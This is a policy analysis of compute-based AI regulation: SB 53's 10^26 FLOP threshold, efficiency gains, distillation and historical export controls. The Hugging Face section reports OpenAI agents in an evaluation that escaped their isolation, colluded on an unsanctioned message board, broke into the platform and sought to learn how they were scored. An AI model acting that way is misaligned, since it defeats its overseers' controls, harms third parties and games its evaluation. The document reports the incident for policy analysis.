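Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

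o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Two analysts at Epoch AI, Ho and Berg, estimated in 2025 that the move to such models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Gundlach and colleagues report. These models need much more inference compute, however, so users pay for part of the gain every time they run one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was an index based on unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas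 may have been slower.

Ivanov measured how much models improve at constant loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its loss and release date. At constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace (35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss. Not all of that is algorithmic, since developers also used more compute for reinforcement learning. He is unsure whether the result applies to leading companies' closed models.

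The two kinds of measure disagreed again in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but the broad capability indices did not. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Estimating A from loss alone can therefore miss large gains, as it would have in 2024 and 2025, and may at other times overstate how much more capable the finished models are.

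### The frontier and the cost of catching up

The compute needed to reproduce a capability that somebody has already demonstrated can fall much faster than the compute needed to reach one that no earlier model had. A follower knows that the capability is attainable and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it. A follower can also use distillation, in which case its own training run can be small because the leader has already done much of the work.

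In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* and give the example of o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at a small fraction of the price.

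Roodman measured what it costs to run a model, so it would be a mistake to use 13 as the yearly growth of A. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, and it can fall even while training compute rises. Developers often use extra FLOP to train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han put this overtraining at up to 100 times the recommended amount for frontier models.

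The o3 example also doesn't show how quickly an outsider could catch up. OpenAI made both models, so the team behind Luna could use o3, its training data and what the company had learned from building it. A rival without that access would have to use published methods, its own research and what it could distil from o3's public answers.

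## Capable models below 10^26 FLOP in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, making that the first year a statute used 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Three months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major companies to exceed it soon, and warned that better algorithms could also produce riskier models below it. Anthropic seems to have exceeded the threshold and also used better algorithms to produce riskier models below it.

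### What Anthropic disclosed

In a statement on 4 December that gave few figures, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that some of the year's Claude models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家. The totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a follow-up by McCandlish. SB 53 also counts both stages, so Anthropic's totals are comparable with the law's on this point.

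Anthropic had reasons not to disclose this. AI companies usually keep training totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors. He also used the disclosure to argue for tighter rules, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. But the statement also makes the company look good, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

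Anthropic did not give a total for any particular model or explain its accounting. It is unclear whether it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, and which number format it uses. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, on 8-bit numbers, and SB 53 counts either kind of operation as one. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, says 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as fast as 16-bit on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin design. Two developers could therefore run the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ severalfold.

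Nesov thinks the models below the threshold probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0. He reads the statement as consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, and assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. That figure is a guess, and his earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for Opus 4 models now looks at least three times too high. If his Fable figure is also three times too high, Fable 5.0 is right at the threshold.

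Other outsiders suspected that Mythos used an unusually large training run. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that its abilities might come from a jump in training compute too big to repeat. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calls extra compute a likely factor, although Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

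If these outsiders are right, some of Anthropic's models are above the threshold and others are below it. Todd describes Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before Mythos, as clearly better than its predecessor at practical agentic tasks. By Nesov's estimate, California's law would not have treated Opus 4.6 as a frontier model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated in August and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators were scoring them.

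California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That word can mislead, because an incident has to pass two tests before a developer must report it. The first is compute, since the duty covers only frontier models. The second is severity. The law requires reports only of "critical" incidents, and it recognises four kinds:

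- death or bodily injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
- death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

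The severity test would probably have excluded the break-in regardless of how much compute the models took to train. Intrusions into software platforms rarely injure anyone, and few cause close to the billion dollars of damage that would make one catastrophic under the law. The clause on deception comes closest to covering the break-in, because the agents got around their isolation. But it would have applied only if OpenAI concluded that the agents did so by deceiving the company and that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

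According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the test relied on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone. He may have good grounds for thinking OpenAI's models were below the threshold, but he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

The state has responded mainly by seeking to widen the duties. Governor Newsom ordered a review in September in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting report came out on 18 November. Its main recommendations, listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that the state require reports of more kinds of incident, set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and gain the power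 to order a dangerous model shut down. The list does not include a lower compute threshold, although standards for every developer would make the threshold less important. It fits the view that the definition of an incident was at least as much of a problem as the FLOP count.

California's legislators had narrowed the law deliberately. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's sponsors excluded models below the compute threshold as one of several changes to answer opponents. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, and signing this one instead. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law by August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

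The missing report is a failure for this law in particular. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators decide on firmer rules, and a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents is that kind of evidence. Despite the missing report, California was still able to sue OpenAI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state did so on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

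### Compute that the training total leaves out

Regulators could offset steady gains in pretraining efficiency by periodically lowering the FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that this is unlikely to be enough, because developers are also changing which kinds of computation make a model capable. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so the total was a fair guide to capability.

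Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length, has weakened that link. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of doctoral-level science and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so o1-high's total training compute would be less than a tenth higher than GPT-4o's. If OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining, Epoch AI thinks the scores would have barely changed.

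OpenAI has not confirmed how the two models are related, and o1-high also writes much longer answers, so some of its gain comes from inference compute. The comparison is cleaner for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Compute used for reasoning training counts under SB 53, but the law weights every operation equally, regardless of how much capability it adds. As developers use more compute for this training, their totals will rise and more models may cross 10^26 FLOP. In 2025, Epoch AI found that reasoning training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The faster growth could not last long, and Anthropic's totals for 2026 mostly stayed below the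 threshold, even with reinforcement learning included.

Distillation raises a different problem, because a student model's ability comes partly from the compute used to train its teacher and to generate the teacher outputs it imitates. Policies usually count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. Leading companies now commonly use distillation, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller models in its Llama 4 family from a much larger one.

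Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the student model learns from finished text. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, which Epoch AI regards as an extreme case. Models can also filter or grade other data, or build practice environments with tasks and marking schemes. It is hard to say which of these count as generating data.

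A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the quality of its scoring strongly affects what the other model learns. Developers may generate millions of answers to build a reward model, and the compute this uses may not be included in the total for the model they release.

A model can become more capable after training ends if it has more inference compute or if its developer connects it to a web browser or programming tools. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model a much more capable programmer by giving it access to tools and files. It is difficult to separate the effects of these changes from those of training. In its study of recent progress, Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived within the same few months.

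| Use of compute | In SB 53's total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, with the same weight per operation |
| Training a student model | Yes |
| Training its teacher and producing the teacher's outputs | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned |
| Building reward models | Unclear; a regulator could argue that it is part of reinforcement learning |
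| Inference and tools after release | No |

A legislature could count the missing kinds of compute, as the EU has done for synthetic data generation, but a broader total would not necessarily measure capability better. Epoch AI points out that researchers have a poor understanding of how much each kind of compute contributes, and an even poorer one of how the kinds interact. For instance, reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained model.

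### Why nobody can balance a compute account

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that rewording an AI law could not provide, because plutonium is conserved, apart from small and predictable losses through decay. A kilogram that leaves one plant must therefore end up somewhere else. If a reprocessing plant ships 10 kg to a fuel factory, the factory's receipts should show 10 kg. If some goes missing on the way, the material balance has a gap, and an inspector can look for the gap months later by measuring what is left.

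Unlike nuclear material, computing operations leave nothing behind to measure. Electricity bills, cloud invoices and the developer's logs do survive a training run, and Epoch AI counts the ability to audit them as one of compute's strengths. These records show that chips were in use, but a regulator has to rely on the developer's description of each job to learn which model it was for. If a log is missing, the regulator has no second quantity to check the records against.

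Distillation makes the accounting harder still, because one teacher model can train any number of students without being used up. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a teacher and distils ten students from it. If a regulator adds the teacher's full compute to each student's total, all ten small models count as frontier models and the same operations are counted ten times. If the regulator divides the compute equally, each student's share is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that share shrinks whenever the developer adds another student, though no existing student becomes less capable. If the regulator ignores the teacher's compute, the students' totals leave out much of what made them capable. None of these conventions is obviously right, whereas the rule for plutonium follows from the fact that a kilogram of it can be in only one place at a time.

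### What the threshold still catches

By outside estimates, the largest training runs behind models available in 2026 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and those models were also among the most capable. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing mostly where developers use the most compute, so the threshold can still work as a first filter even if it misses some models.

The law has also had some use against the biggest developers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Whether or not the accusation is correct, the group could make it only because the law turns companies' published safety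 commitments into obligations.

A company also becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. If Fable crossed it, Anthropic has to maintain a safety framework even though most of its models fall below it. That is a substantial benefit, but the framework and incident reporting have to cover only the frontier models. The threshold therefore identifies the right companies more reliably than the right models.

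A compute threshold works least well for developers that never train a very large model. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26 FLOP, although US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting operations would not have revealed that weakness, because it concerns how the developer trained the model to behave.

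How much a missed model matters depends on the law's other provisions. California has no procedure for adding a dangerous model below the threshold, while the European Commission can designate one. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP also covers more models. Some of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP are evidently above 10^25, because McCandlish expects more of them to be regulated if California adopts the lower threshold, as Anthropic has recommended since June. EU law already presumes that those models pose systemic risk.

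## How long a fixed compute line lasts

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, a regulator can work out when a given capability will slip below a fixed threshold. Suppose the capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and better methods halve that requirement every h months. After t months a developer needs:

compute needed = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

The requirement has fallen tenfold when 2^(t/h) equals 10, which takes log₂(10) × h months, or 3.32 × h.

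Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the halving time for language models was eight months. A halving time of four months means an eightfold gain each year, slightly slower than rumours from inside AI companies suggest, and sixteen months is near the slow end of published estimates. The table starts from 32,000 chips, the number that can complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Tenfold fall takes | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
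|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8× | 13 months | 4,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 27 months | 11,000 | 4,000 | 1,400 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 53 months | 19,000 | 11,000 | 6,700 |

How long a threshold of T FLOP lasts depends on how far above it the capability starts:

lifetime = h × log₂(C0 / T)

A capability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP stays above a 10^26 threshold for about 6, 13 or 25 months at the three rates. One that first appears at 10^26 falls below the threshold with the next improvement in training methods. Lowering the threshold adds a fixed amount of time. Cutting it to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would add between 13 and 53 months, depending on the rate.

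### Cheaper chips

Chips also get cheaper, which lowers the cost of a training run without changing its FLOP count. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends into one measure, the performance that a given sum spent on compute will buy. They cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues, and K0 is today's cost:

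cost = K0 × 2^(−t/h) × 2^(−t/24)

The cost then halves every H months, where 1/H = 1/h + 1/24. For a run that costs $125 million today, this gives:

| Halving time for compute | Halving time for cost | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 months | $11 million | $1 million | $86,000 |
| 8 months | 6 months | $31 million | $7.8 million | $2 million |
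| 16 months | 9.6 months | $53 million | $22 million | $9.3 million |

Two historical cases fall within this range. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. The compute needed for that accuracy was halving every nine months, and combining this with the two-year trend in chips predicts almost the same halving time for cost. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies a halving time of about seven months.

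The two-year trend for chips may be out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, which could keep rental prices high for some time.

The same calculation for plutonium or HEU has no decay term for the amount needed. A state that needs 8 kg of plutonium today will still need 8 kg in ten years, although the cost of obtaining it can fall. The electricity needed to enrich one SQ of uranium fell about 48-fold between diffusion and modern centrifuges, or between five and six halvings, but the SQ stayed at 25 kg of uranium-235. Even the eightfold cut in the SQ that Cochran and Paine proposed would be only three halvings, and physical limits allow little further reduction. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed for an AI capability falls eightfold in two years, and it can keep falling after that.

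### Where the formula fails

The formula can't hold forever. With a halving time of eight months, twenty years of progress would shrink a run of 10^26 FLOP to about four minutes on a single chip. Each capability presumably requires some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows what it is.

A changing rate matters more over a few years, and the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss record may be a sign of one. Such a change can make a threshold outdated much sooner. If the halving time is eight months for the first year and four months after that, a tenfold fall takes 19 months instead of 27.

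According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Both men work for companies that gain from high expectations, but if they are right, a regulator who plans on the historical rate of progress has no margin for the faster rate.

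The compute needed for a given capability probably halves more slowly for small developers than for the leading companies. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements on small language models and sorted them by whether they depend on scale. Those that work at any scale were together worth up to 3.5 times as much compute. Those that depend on large amounts of compute made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. As the compute needed for a capability falls, developers can reach it with smaller training runs. Many new methods help less in smaller runs, so later halvings should take longer than earlier ones.

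Secrecy slows small developers too. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to catch up: improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, for instance to generate synthetic training data.

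A developer who trains on a leading model's outputs doesn't have to wait for algorithms to improve. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that let companies imitate frontier capabilities for a fraction of the development time and cost. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals as copying it. It reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent, so this shortcut may be getting harder.

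Some harmful uses have never needed much training compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that people could run campaigns of societal harm using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and relatively modest compute. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly 17 times as many as a 500-billion-parameter model would need. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. For capabilities like these, C0 is below the threshold from the start, so the formula gives a negative lifetime.

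### Errors in both directions

Growing budgets push an increasing number of ordinary models above a fixed threshold, even as dangerous capabilities become achievable below it. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses less than a tenth of the share of world capacity it used two years earlier.

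In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models this will bring above each threshold. They first projected the total compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median cumulative totals from 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

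| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year adds more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning warn that the numbers could strain the agencies supervising these models and burden a growing number of developers. Their totals aren't the same as the number of regulated models, since some models will be available only in China, for example, and companies that modify existing models may add to the count.

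They tested the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. But they had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this support is weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from investment in the largest training run and reached a similar median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios gave 10 and 80.

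No complete public count exists for 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025, with 33 models. Interpolating between the year-end medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast gives about 34 for that date, so the forecast for 10^25 was on track, although Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. Only two models on the list had numerical estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

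The forecast for 10^26 now looks more doubtful because it relies on developers turning bigger budgets into bigger training runs, and Anthropic mostly did not. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $125 million used above for a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 0.3% of a year's spending, so Anthropic could easily have afforded to exceed the threshold with every model. If other companies also kept most of their models below it, the true number above 10^26 is probably well short of the forecast's median of 24.

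Better algorithms also make the count less reliable. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets high scores from little compute, so this approach will tend to overestimate how much compute it used. That would fit McCandlish's complaint that outsiders think Anthropic uses more compute than it does.

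Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one error but makes the other worse. Heim and Koessler say it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move over time. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators would have reason to raise it if experience shows that the models it covers pose little risk, or if it starts to cover companies with few resources. How well society can cope with attacks and failures also matters. On Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in 53 more models. If the halving time is eight months, the cut would also extend coverage by 27 months.

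### Who meets a new danger first

When training becomes more efficient, developers with small budgets can reproduce capabilities that used to be out of reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets more performance from an unchanged budget, which they call the performance effect. The developers who spend the most therefore move ahead while the others reach the capabilities those top spenders used to have.

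The paper illustrates this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the medium-sized company, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has a more capable model. If Capability X is dangerous, the large company is likely to encounter it first, though it may not notice without careful testing.

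The largest developers can also widen their lead by spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The largest developers' lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains help only those who are still behind.

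If the argument is right, an ageing threshold is less of a problem than the decay formula suggests, because the newest dangers should still appear in the models of the biggest spenders, which regulators already watch. Anthropic's disclosure complicates this, because some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure is consistent with Pilz and colleagues, who focus on how much a developer invests, since Anthropic is among the biggest investors. But it suggests that a company's total spending on compute is a better guide to where new dangers will appear than the size of any one training run.

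### Lead time and how it fails

The gap between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to reckless or malicious developers gives everyone else time to prepare. The cost formula gives a rough idea of how long that is. If a leader spends R times as much on training as a follower whose budget stays the same, the follower catches up with the leader's present capability once its cost has fallen by a factor of R:

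lead time = H × log₂(R)

A leader that spends 100 times as much as a follower has a lead of 23, 40 or 64 months at the three rates used above. If it spends 10 times as much, the lead is only 11, 20 or 32 months. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the lead, so the leader stays in front but everyone else has less time. The lead also shrinks if the follower's budget grows; if that budget doubles every year, the middle estimate for a hundredfold difference drops from 40 months to 27.

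Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Developers could also use their best models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This time keeps running out even if frontier developers pause, because followers continue to catch up.

The formula assumes that every follower has to train its own model. When a company publishes its model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, the lead time for that model drops to zero, and the company can't take the weights back. Theft has the same effect for whoever steals the weights, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Distillation gives a less exact copy but can still remove most of the wait. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu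 distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

Even a long lead is of little use if attackers can act faster than defenders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Lead time is supposed to let defenders find and fix flaws first. Firefox's developers had done that, but the model worked backwards from their security patches to the flaws before the patches reached users. Defenders would therefore also need to get patches to the browser's more than 200 million users more quickly.

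Biology may be harder to defend. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In such cases they suggest controlling the other things an attacker would need, by restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Those controls would work however little compute the attacker's model took to train.

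## Ways to keep a moving threshold current

American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they used a limit on speed to control exports of powerful computers. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit, so the government raised it nearly a thousandfold in ten years. This experience is useful to anyone writing an AI threshold, although a threshold tied to a dangerous capability has to move down rather than up.

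### Export limits on supercomputers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to a communist country, to keep adversaries from using fast machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. Then manufacturers around the world began selling personal computers by the million, and officials had to decide which machines were still worth controlling. From 1984, the US and Japan coordinated their exports of the ten or so fastest models, listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a number, 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures speed, so these figures can't be compared directly with the FLOP totals in AI laws.

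*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records the main changes. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the later rows show the limit for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year | Exports needed a licence above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
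| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

On average the limit doubled about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last increase, because a popular server with 32 of these chips would have reached 190,000 MTOPS. Even so, the rules often lagged behind the market. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations already exceeded it.

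Congress slowed the process further because members worried about sales to China. A defence act for 1998 required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to the countries in the table. To raise that speed, the president had to justify the change in a report and then wait six months. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the act required him to keep them.

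MTOPS was also failing as a measure because it rated one machine at a time. A buyer could link several permitted machines into a cluster faster than any single machine the rules allowed, and a House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, adopted a new measure called weighted teraflops, and American rules were using it by June 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Clusters undermined MTOPS in roughly the same way that distillation undermines a FLOP total, because both add capability that the measure doesn't count.

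### When a threshold is tenable

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, examined whether the controls still made sense. It starts from three premises: some important military problems can't be solved well without fast computers, some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers effectively. From these it derives a test with two bounds.

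A workable threshold has to fall between two bounds. The lower bound is the computing speed below which control is hopeless. It depends on what hostile countries can build for themselves and on how many machines manufacturers sell, how small the machines are and how many dealers handle them. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military use that requires more than the lower bound. If nothing dangerous needs more computing than anyone can freely buy, no workable threshold exists.

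For mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a cluster of operational uses, such as defence against cruise missiles, at about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have passed the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, too high for controls to cover the first cluster, and to exceed 16,000 before 2000, well above the second. They guessed that most military uses were already possible on computers nobody could control, or would be by the end of the decade.

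Their main practical recommendation was a review at least once a year, with a published method and reliable data. Earlier reviews had been infrequent, and the government tended to put them off until industry pressure became too great.

The limits that followed in 1996 only partly met the test. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was at the bottom of the first military cluster, but the military limit of 2,000 was less than half the speed at which, according to the study, control became possible. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, called the study a key element in the government's decision but found that it lacked empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and his co-authors had about three months for the work and acknowledged that some errors remained.

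Later increases relied on even less of the test. In 2000 GAO complained that the executive branch had never stated which security interests the limits protected, or how countries of concern could benefit from the computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS again rested mainly on how widely available such machines were. Officials were still tracking the lower bound but had largely stopped considering the upper one. Revising a limit this way keeps it current with the market, but nobody can tell whether it still prevents anything.

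For AI, the gap between the bounds closes from both sides. Cheaper chips raise the amount of computing anyone can buy without attracting notice, as they did in the 1990s, and better algorithms lower the amount a dangerous capability needs. At the middle rates used earlier, a gap of a factor of 100 would close in about 40 months. An exporter's government could respond to a rising lower bound by raising the limit and giving up on controlling some uses, but raising an AI threshold would only release the capability sooner.

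A reporting rule is easier to sustain than an export ban, because a regulator can require developers to report training runs even if anyone can buy the chips. The regulator still has to find developers who don't comply, which is harder for smaller runs.

Lowering an AI threshold also involves different politics from raising the MTOPS limit. Computer makers pressed for every increase in the MTOPS limit because it let them sell more. Lowering an AI threshold brings in companies that were previously exempt, which gives them a reason to resist, much as the IAEA's member states have when a smaller SQ would mean more inspections.

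### Leaving revision to officials

The simplest way to avoid passing a new law for every change is to let an agency alter the number. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through a "delegated act", a rule that the Commission writes under powers granted by the legislature. The rule takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

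The power helps only if the Commission uses it, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change. The article also doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Under the article, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which could justify raising it if the largest training runs keep growing.

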